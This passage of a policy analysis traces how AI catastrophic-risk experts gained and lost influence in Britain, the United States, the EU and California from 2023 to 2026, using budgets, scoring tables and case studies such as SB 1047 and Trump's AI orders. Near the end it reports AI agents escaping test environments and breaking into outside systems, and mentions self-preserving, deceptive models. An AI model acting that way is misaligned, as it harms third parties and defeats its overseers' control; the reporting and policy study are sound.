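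The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story of November 2026 carried by ABC News. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) set aside £60 million for the British institute in 2026/27 in its research plans. That is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so the Associated Press's comparison is correct.

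The staffing gap is about as wide. The American institute had around a dozen people in October 2024, while the British one now has more than 100 technical specialists. But the American count is two years old and may include non-technical staff.

The ratio between British and American spending depends on what is counted. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million going through the centre, so the American figure is a maximum. If all of NIST's AI work is counted, the United States spends about two-thirds as much as the British institute, though much of that work has little to do with catastrophic risks.

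Both budgets are tiny compared with a frontier laboratory's. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly expected to lose about $5 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, which implies spending of nearly $9 billion. That is over 100 times the British institute's present budget and almost 900 times the American centre's. The institutes do not need as much money, because testing a model costs far less than building one and serving it to millions of people. But they have to compete with the laboratories for researchers and computing power.

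The companies can also afford large gifts. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At face value, this is more than three times the AI Security Institute's yearly budget, although the credits presumably cost the companies less.

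### Did British money fall when the language changed?

| Financial year (April to March) | Institute's budget | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | part of the taskforce's first £100m | Bletchley summit; Sunak founds the institute |
| 2024/25 | no separate yearly figure | Labour takes office; Kyle renames the institute |
| 2025/26 | £66m | Labour's promised AI bill does not appear |
| 2026/27 | £60m, before the new money | AI agents escape from tests; ministers promise another £120m |
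| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £60m a year, before the new money | |

The institute's funding did not collapse after the renaming. Two months later, in April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million and called this "continued investment". In that June's spending review, ministers gave it £240 million for the following four years, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* had listed its funding in 2024 as £100 million until 2030. If it had no other committed funding, Labour greatly increased its budget after removing "safety" from its name.

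However, without a yearly figure from before the renaming, we can't tell whether the £66 million was itself a cut. The plan then cut the budget by 9 per cent, to £60 million, in 2026/27 and held it there for the next three years. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16 per cent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was to "maintain current operations". Over the same period, it planned to more than double the budget of ARIA, the research funding agency. Ministers were protecting the institute, but expanding it was no longer one of their top priorities.

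That changed after the incidents of summer 2026. The additional £120 million is twice the institute's yearly budget, though the Treasury did not say how long it has to last. Spread over four years, it would raise the budget to £90 million a year.

### The American centre's money and its purpose

In Washington, the institute had $10 million for 2024/25, and the centre that replaced it, which had a different job, still had about that much in 2026. The administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the centre's parent agency, NIST, by $325 million for 2026, but a House panel voted for an increase instead, according to MeriTalk. By May 2025 NIST had about 420 fewer employees, according to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion*, though this total covers the whole agency. In April 2026, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's AI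 work, including the centre. OpenAI also wanted the centre to have more money.

For 2027 the administration itself has asked for a large increase, from $11 million to $28 million. But NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) says the money is to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In March, NIST (2026) had listed the centre's five areas of focus:

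- the adoption of AI throughout the American economy;
- international conditions that favour American AI;
- competition with China;
- secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

The list does not include loss of control or biological or chemical weapons. The centre still tests models for dangerous capabilities, and some of the new money might pay for that. But most of the budget's stated purposes have little to do with catastrophic risks, so a budget two and a half times as large does not by itself show that the experts on those risks succeeded.

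The British institute's purpose changed less, although DSIT's *Performance report* explained the new name by a focus on AI risks to national security.

### Testing by consent

According to its parent department's latest annual report, the British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers (DSIT). But the developers decide which models it sees and when. In 2024 a committee of MPs was already worried by reports that some companies had not let the institute test models before release, despite agreeing to at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly. By autumn 2026 the institute had many more specialists, but Narayan still had to spend weeks negotiating to keep its access. More money and staff had made the institute better at testing, but had not given it a right to access the models.

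Labour once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, this was meant to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. It would have made the institute harder to abolish, but a company could presumably still have refused testing unless ministers also made the testing agreements binding, as Kyle had planned.

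Ministers still oppose a general duty on AI companies to submit to tests. In early December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He has a point, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and could launch them elsewhere first. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

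These figures suggest that regulation delays model releases, but only modestly. Britain has no law on frontier models and still had delays, and the share of models delayed was only four percentage points higher in the EU, which has the AI Act and many other digital laws. But the percentages count all models equally, and a country that relies on the newest model for its cyber defences could suffer badly from a single delay.

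The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could change the legal position if Smith is right about the scope of its new clause. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but the bill had not become law by 28 November, when Business Quarter published *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Why budgets and headcounts can mislead

Budgets often reflect old decisions. The British plan for 2026/27 came from a spending review in June 2025, so the £60 million reflects what Starmer's ministers wanted a year before the agents escaped. The extra money in October 2026 was the first sign of what Burnham's government wanted. American budgets can also be late. Congress settled the 2026 fiscal year's budget in January 2026, three months after the fiscal year began.

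Planned budgets may also differ from what a government spends. DSIT warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between years or programmes.

An institute's headcount shows how much technical work it can do, but not whether ministers follow its advice. The British institute, for example, kept growing while Labour failed to produce its AI bill. A small staff can matter more if the law gives it a role in enforcement. The 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit can support an order to change a model, while the British institute's staff can only recommend a change.

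### A simple score

The scale below scores access, resources and legal power separately, from 0 to 3 points each, to show how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

| Points | Experts' access | Testing body's yearly budget | Legal power over frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no known regular contact | none of its own | companies cooperate voluntarily |
| 1 | regular consultation only | under $25m | companies must report to the government |
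| 2 | a senior post or official advisory role | $25m to $100m | the government can require or carry out tests |
| 3 | a direct line to the head of government | over $100m | the government can also take a model off the market |

These are the scores for Britain and the United States each December.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: access | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Britain: resources | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
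| Britain: legal power | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Britain: total** | **5** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| United States: access | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| United States: resources | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States: legal power | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **United States: total** | **3** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

Several of these scores are judgements. Britain gets 3 for access in 2023 because Hogarth reported to Sunak, and 2 afterwards because Bengio continued to lead the international report with a secretariat in the British institute. Narayan told Parliament that Burnham has an AI taskforce that reports directly to him, but its chair, Lord Vallance, is a former government chief scientific adviser who does not come from the AI safety field. If Vallance relies on people from that field, Britain may deserve another 3. The British resource scores for 2023 and 2024 are estimates because there is no yearly budget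 to base them on.

The United States scores 2 for access in 2023 because of RAND's part in Biden's executive order and Buchanan's White House post. Someone who sees Buchanan mainly as a China specialist might give it a 1. The score of 0 for 2026 leaves out Burns, who had arrived and left by the end of April.

The experts lost access in both countries, slightly in Britain and steeply in the United States, but they lost no ground on funding in either. Britain's funding score would rise to 3 if ministers spent the extra £120 million within about eight years, and the US score would rise to 2 if Congress approved the $28 million. The US score for legal power rose with Biden's reporting duties and fell when Trump revoked them, while Britain never had any such powers. The EU would score 3 for 2026, after two years in which experts elsewhere were said to be losing influence.

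The total scores show a clear rise and fall in Washington and a small dip in London, but they give a one-point change in access the same weight as a one-point change in legal power, without good reason. Each score also covers a wide range, so Britain's score for resources stayed at 2 even though its technical staff tripled.

The score for legal power can also leave out what a government does without a law. The United States gets 1 point for 2024, for reporting rules that gave the government no power to stop a release. It gets 0 for 2026, although the administration got OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 that summer.

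## Why did access shrink in 2024 and 2025?

A new president with other priorities explains most of the access that the experts lost in Washington. But they had already suffered setbacks in France, Britain and California before Trump returned to office in January 2025, and those need other explanations. Observers have offered six causes for the decline:

- new governments with other priorities;
- rivalry with China, which a new model from DeepSeek sharpened in January 2025;
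- lobbying by AI companies and investors, and the investment they promised;
- counter-experts who told governments that the risks were speculative;
- damage to the experts' own reputation;
- fading alarm, as no visible catastrophe followed the warnings of 2023.

Timing helps to distinguish the possible causes. France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for AI models in November 2023. In July 2024, Labour left its promised AI bill out of the King's Speech, and preparations for the Paris summit were under way. That September, California's governor vetoed a safety bill.

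*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes steady progress rather than a decline, from expert alarm in 2023 to new institutions by 2025, and concludes that fear of losing control of AI had become a mainstream priority. But its main examples, such as Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the network of institutes agreed in Seoul, predate the summer of 2024.

### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

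On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors were there to ensure that AGI benefited humanity, even at investors' expense. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, held two of the six board seats. The other four members voted Altman out: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora; Helen Toner of CSET; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

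Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of a charity that supports effective altruist projects, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. The directors explained very little, so other people offered their own explanations. The article assumed that the directors believed they were protecting humanity from future superhuman AI. Roberts (2023) quoted a remark that, if this was an "AI safety coup", the board had "just torched $80B of value". He expected the affair to make effective altruism even less popular.

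More than 500 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signed it too, and on 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who helped found effective altruism, said it had turned out that the directors "couldn't fire him, and that was bad" (*Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

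Later evidence does not support the claim that the directors removed Altman over AI safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that finding, but the directors' own accounts are similar. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, after she co-published a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's (Fortune, 2024).

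Toner and Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, and Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court he was honest, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Safety was still indirectly at stake, because a board cannot restrain a chief executive who misleads it, but nobody has shown that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous model.

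The affair does not seem to have reduced the experts' access much at first. By the following summer the US Commerce Department had appointed Christiano, 16 companies had signed the Seoul commitments and the EU had adopted the AI Act. Effective altruism's reputation had already collapsed in 2022, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* points out, before most governments started listening to the experts. The damage shows up more in resistance to the experts, such as the complaints about Christiano's links to the movement.

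The experts also lost OpenAI as an ally. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked senators in May 2023 to require licenses for AI developers, but in 2024 the company opposed a milder bill in California.

### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 with three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's political arm; Encode Justice, a youth group; and a progressive organisation that wanted a public computing cluster for academics. Besides meeting the bill's compute threshold, a model had to cost at least $100 million to be covered, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers of covered models would have had to run safety tests, publish their safeguards and the conditions for shutting a model down, and accept liability for catastrophic harm. A new state board would have overseen these developers.

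The main arguments below come from Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) and from an account that supporters gave anonymously to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Point in dispute | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | methods for measuring and reducing the risks are "still in their infancy" | companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and Congress is not acting |
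| Which risks | the bill favours "hypothetical existential risks" over misinformation and deepfakes | someone could use a model for bioterrorism |
| Open models | developers cannot control what other people do with their models | terrorists will not obey rules aimed at users, so the developer has to act |
| Cost | the bill puts California's economy at risk for little benefit | it covers only models that cost over $100 million |

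Eight Democratic members of Congress from California argued against the bill in a letter to Governor Newsom. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, said it wanted AI regulation but feared that this bill would shut out small open-source developers.

Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, as did Anthropic after Wiener amended it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor and investor in several AI companies. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, written by a supporter of the bill, Andreessen Horowitz hired a confidant of Newsom as a lobbyist and Conway reportedly lobbied hard. Some opponents circulated a poll with loaded wording. When people from both camps agreed on a fairer question, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

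The state Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill regulated models by size and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

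The bill's supporters did not believe him, because neither side had asked him to regulate small models. Astral Codex Ten suspected that he was repaying Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021, which is possible, but the blog offers no direct evidence. The political scientist Thad Kousser gave KQED a simpler explanation: politicians who could not judge the bill for themselves heard many people in the industry call it dangerous, and a veto seemed safer. Haas expects uncertain leaders to turn to experts, but in Kousser's account their uncertainty helped the industry.

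The bill's opponents also had an expert on their side. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and one of the best-known AI scientists in the United States, wrote an article against the bill, which the eight members of Congress cited. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Newsom chose her to lead a group that would propose new safeguards (Fortune, 2024). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that calls for more evidence are often a pretext for delay, and that AI companies influence much of the evidence. This only partly fits Newsom's case, because he signed SB 53 a year later. The experts got a law, but without the liability rules and the new board.

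### What lobbying explains

Lobbying also preceded the policy shift in Europe. Cédric O, who had a stake in Mistral, warned in 2023 that the AI Act "could kill Mistral", and France then opposed binding rules for models. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) cites this lobbying and Macron's long-standing support for start-ups as reasons for France's change of position.

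Companies do not seem to win by bringing better evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined public comments to US federal regulators and found that businesses cited less evidence of every type than other commenters did. It says the industry's "enormous advantage" is in the media, lobbying and testimony to Congress.

Companies lobbied just as hard in Brussels, but lawmakers there kept binding rules, and experts such as Bengio went on to write the details. Several of the largest companies had also sided with the experts in 2023. Lobbying therefore better explains why governments weakened or dropped particular rules than why they stopped consulting the experts.

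### New leaders with other priorities

Kraus puts Trump's influence first among the causes. In their 2023 code of conduct, the G7 countries asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. The G7 leaders' statement on AI of June 2025 does not contain the word "safety". Kraus argues that many Republicans took "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and that other leaders avoided the subject so as not to antagonize Trump.

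Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts* notes that the Republican Party had promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order. Trump revoked it to keep that campaign promise, not because of new findings about AI. The experts' case had not changed since a few months earlier, when Christiano held a senior post.

A change of government does not explain why access shrank in France or California. Macron had been president since 2017, and his government went from proposing duties for general-purpose AI to opposing them in 18 months. Newsom was in office before, during and after the fight over SB 1047. Britain did change governments, but Labour had promised stricter rules than the Conservatives, so the election should have helped the experts. Their access shrank because Starmer's ministers cared more about growth.

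### DeepSeek's R1 as a shock

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. When investors took notice a week later, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell about 17 per cent in a day. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and Trump called it a wake-up call, according to CSET. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become his AI adviser, said the model reinforced that decision (FGS Global, 2025).

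People drew very different lessons from R1. American lawmakers and technology companies asked for tighter controls on chip exports, tariffs and clearer federal standards, and the law firm Mintz (2025) was unsure whether Trump's hands-off approach would last. European technology leaders were encouraged, because R1 suggested that a company could compete without the most advanced chips (Semafor's *European AI firms encouraged by DeepSeek in scramble to catch up* (2025)). Some experts even saw China's progress as evidence that regulation need not hold back innovation, as Kroet and Khatsenkova (2025) reported in *Is DeepSeek a wake up call for Europe’s AI innovators?*

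The French think tank Ifri (2025) doubted the comparison between R1 and Sputnik. It thought the reaction was more like an earlier alarm over Huawei's phones, and argued that the US government regularly singles out a rival to spur its own technology industry. If so, R1 was partly an opportunity to pursue policies that Americans already wanted.

Rivalry with China also began long before DeepSeek released R1. Biden restricted chip sales to China in October 2022 and still imposed reporting duties on American developers a year later. China's leaders were in the same race, and their safety scientists kept their access. So rivalry does not force a government to stop listening to safety experts.

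R1 probably made the decline steeper by giving ministers who wanted to promote AI a reason to hurry. It was released three weeks before the Paris summit, during a contest to announce investments. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* lists $137 billion from the Bank of China alongside the American and French plans. But the decline began before R1's release, when Bouverot had already planned the summit's programme and Clifford had written his growth plan for Britain.

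### Did the alarm fade?

No catastrophe followed the warnings of 2023, and AI companies began to earn a lot of money. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, by ten percentage points in France and Germany and four in the United States. A politician who had heard warnings of extinction in 2023 and then saw voters start using chatbots could easily have concluded that the experts had exaggerated the danger.

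However, that optimism was rising during the experts' best year as well as at the start of their decline. France, Germany and Italy also turned against binding rules in the same month as the Bletchley summit, when alarm was near its height. And the evidence of danger was growing. The Japan Times (2025) called it worrying that governments were losing interest just as researchers were describing self-preserving and deceptive behaviour in AI models. Politicians' sense of urgency may well have faded anyway, but nobody measured it, so this explanation is hard to test.

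### What people in the field concluded

Soon after the Paris summit, Leicht, who shares many of the AI safety movement's aims, argued in the essay *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the movement's methods no longer worked. In 2023 politicians knew that they did not understand AI, so they welcomed experts who could explain it and accepted their warnings too. By 2025 politicians thought they understood it, so the experts had to compete like any other lobby, which they did badly.

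The experts no longer seemed neutral either. An aide could find out which side someone had taken on SB 1047 with one search. Leicht thought AI safety was close enough to the Democrats to suffer when they lost, but too unimportant to them to benefit from their wins. Polls showed support for regulation, but voters ranked other issues far higher. He blamed this partly on effective altruism's early choice to be an elite movement with little to offer the general public.

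The loss of access partly resembles the decline of trade-in-services experts in the 1980s. Once governments understood their own interests, they needed those experts less. But Leicht thought many politicians still had not grasped what was coming with AI.

Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, written in about November 2025, lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible causes, without ranking them. All three lie outside the safety movement, so her explanation is easier for the movement to accept than RUSI's. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* admits that the safety community expected the Paris summit to respect the process begun at Bletchley, and underestimated how fast political priorities were shifting.

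Whittlestone advised her colleagues to look for policies, such as monitoring what AI can do, that also serve other goals, and to have proposals ready in case an incident revived interest. Leicht warned them not to relabel safety as security unless they gave up some of their demands. He also advised against backing state laws, because opponents would use any bad results to discredit the whole movement.

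### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks made roughly that kind of attack in October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened politicians into passing rules that would hurt its smaller rivals. He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark of Anthropic called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a technology investor who had opposed SB 1047, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

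The following month Sacks widened the charge, accusing a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending $1 billion to turn the public against AI. He relied on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few wealthy donors, mainly Open Philanthropy. He also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

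Weiss-Blatt's figures show that the movement depends heavily on a few donors, but not that their money changed public opinion. The record also doesn't fit the charge of regulatory capture well. If SB 1047 had protected the largest companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had little reason to fight it. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with high revenues, which excludes nearly all start-ups. Anthropic helped shape SB 1047, and such laws may help its reputation for safety, but it also has to obey them.

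Others thought the experts had exaggerated. A writer for Tech Policy Press welcomed the Paris summit because it largely ignored "far-fetched" fears of AI escaping human control. The escapes from test environments in 2026 have weakened that argument, although none came close to threatening humanity. In any case, Sacks made these attacks nine months after Trump had revoked Biden's order. They may have helped keep the experts out of Washington, but they came too late to have caused the initial loss of access.

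### Ranking the explanations

Only the governments in Washington and London withdrew access that the experts already had, and the loss in London was small. In Paris and California, the problem was more that decisions went against the experts than that they lost access. The French government had never given them important posts, and the summits moved from a host who wanted their advice to one who had other advisers. In California, they persuaded the legislature, but the governor decided against them.

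In the EU, the experts gained posts despite lobbying, DeepSeek and American pressure. Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the Commission, and the AI Act provided for expert advice. This suggests that access depends mainly on who governs and whether the law gives experts a role. The table ranks the explanations for the loss of access on that basis.

| Rank | Explanation | Best evidence | Main difficulty | Confidence |
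|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New governments with other priorities | Washington in January 2025 | the same leaders governed France and California throughout | high for Washington, moderate for London |
| 2 | Industry lobbying and promised investment | SB 1047, and the French turn of 2023 | binding rules survived similar lobbying in the EU | high for lost decisions, low for lost access |
| 3 | Counter-experts | the Paris summit, and Li's part in the SB 1047 debate | few signs of them in London, or in Trump's decision | moderate for Paris, low elsewhere |
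| 4 | Rivalry with China and DeepSeek | the investment race of early 2025 | R1 came after most of the setbacks | moderate that it deepened the decline, low that it began it |
| 5 | Damage to the experts' standing | complaints about Christiano, and Leicht's account | access kept growing after the OpenAI crisis | low |
| 6 | Fading alarm | growing optimism in polls | nobody measured politicians' alarm | low |

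The first two causes, the change of government and lobbying, are hard to separate, so their order is the least certain part of this ranking. Musk and the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google attended Trump's inauguration, and AI investors such as Sacks joined his administration. If records show that such people persuaded Trump to promise to repeal Biden's order, lobbying would explain much of what the change of government now seems to explain.

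## Does the record confirm that crises give experts influence?

The shock of 2023 brought the catastrophic-risk experts into government, much as Haas's theory predicts. The shocks of 2026 were closer to what those experts had warned about, but the White House took its advice mainly from security agencies and AI companies. The table shows how well the record supports each of the six predictions from the theory and the objections to it.

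| Prediction | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access jumps after a shock | supported | Hogarth was running a British taskforce within seven months of ChatGPT's release |
| 2. Influence is greatest early | undecided | Britain signed the Bletchley text but passed no law; in the EU, loss of control became a required subject only in 2025 |
| 3. Influence lasts where posts, laws or budgets carry it | supported | the EU kept its rules on models, while Trump cancelled Biden's order with a signature |
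| 4. Access shrinks when political goals change | supported | Washington in January 2025 |
| 5. The experts lose ground to counter-experts | undecided | Paris fits, but Trump seems not to have needed counter-experts |
| 6. A new shock brings the experts back | refuted for the White House, undecided elsewhere | the events of 2026 |

Experts' access to government rose most sharply in Britain. But experts in Brussels had been commenting on the draft AI Act since 2021, and some of their American allies already had White House jobs by then. So a shock helps, but experts can also gain access because lawmakers are working on a bill or because a former colleague is hiring.

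The prediction about early influence fails in the EU. The European Parliament left loss of control off its list of risks in 2023, and Bengio's group added that risk to the code of practice two years later, after the hardest bargaining was over. Chinese officials also wrote more about the danger in 2025 and 2026 than before. Britain and the United States fit the prediction better.

Laws protected the experts' gains better than government posts or funding did. The American testing office, for example, kept its budget, but its stated aims now concern competition more than catastrophe. The evidence that experts' access depends on political goals is stronger, because the research on AI risk became no more reassuring between Christiano's appointment in April 2024 and Trump's return to office. This supports scholars who expect leaders to defer only to advice that suits them.

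### Mythos and the June order

In March 2026 the White House still wanted no new AI regulators and proposed to override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the model.

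Bessent then worked on an executive order with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Cairncross, the national cyber director. *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that Bessent also met Amodei and other AI executives. Some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, but the draft order ruled out mandatory approval, as Tech Policy Press noted.

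Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The Daily Beast reported that Sacks, who had by then stepped back from daily work at the White House, phoned him hours before the ceremony with the industry's objections. Trump cancelled the event and told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that his aides had changed little except the time allowed for the government to examine a model. They cut it from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

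Under the White House text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models the voluntary scheme covers, based on a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA design the scheme with AI developers and must consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST. Outside researchers' only role is to receive assessments, which agencies may share with them "as appropriate".

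The government was again asking to test models before release, as the experts had long wanted. Mark Warner, a senior Democratic senator, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". But Trump restored only part of what he had dismantled. Biden had required companies to report their test results, including those on biological weapons, and had named AI escaping human control as a danger. Trump's scheme is optional and covers hacking.

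Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the shift partly to "rogue behavior" by AI models. He also mentions Mythos and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. These better explain the shift in June, because the most serious known escapes by AI models came to light later that summer. In February, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In a memorandum on 6 June, Trump authorized officials to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with government policy.

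### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

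AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the export controls on Anthropic's latest models the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. Anthropic said the government's directive did not specify the security concerns. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

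Many catastrophic-risk experts want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model, and the US government stopped a model for 18 days. But officials published no test results and used a law meant for exports, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing. There is no public evidence that safety researchers advised them. On the day of the order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that so much discretion could let officials "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic. The export controls made his warning more plausible, although a different department imposed them under different powers.

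### The July breach and Coxon's resignation

In July an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also escaped from tests and got into outside organisations' systems. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this, so the incidents were small examples of what alignment researchers had described for years.

The White House had still not published its testing framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups objected that Congress needed to see the framework to write its own rules. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory body for the leading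 developers, but the order stalled.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that the people building advanced AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. Amodei called for companies to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis said they supported this.

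Daniel Castro tells this story in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* to rebut it. He argues that Hubinger's figure has no empirical basis, since no AI system has tried to exterminate humanity and no model converts today's abilities into a probability of extinction. He adds that a system would have to become far more capable, develop hostile goals, obtain resources and defeat every attempt to contain it. Castro is right that the 10 per cent is a personal judgement, not a measurement. But he writes that researchers have shown some of these steps only "in controlled settings", although an agent had broken into a real company two months earlier.

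The public was worried too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of respondents feared AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

### Trump's answer: "self-policing"

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives for lunch and signed the White House accord with six companies. Mark Zuckerberg had drafted it after getting the idea from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, gathered support, and administration officials helped shape the text, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

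Companies that signed the accord promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", so the July breach did affect the wording. The accord has no penalties or deadlines. Basu reported that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled.

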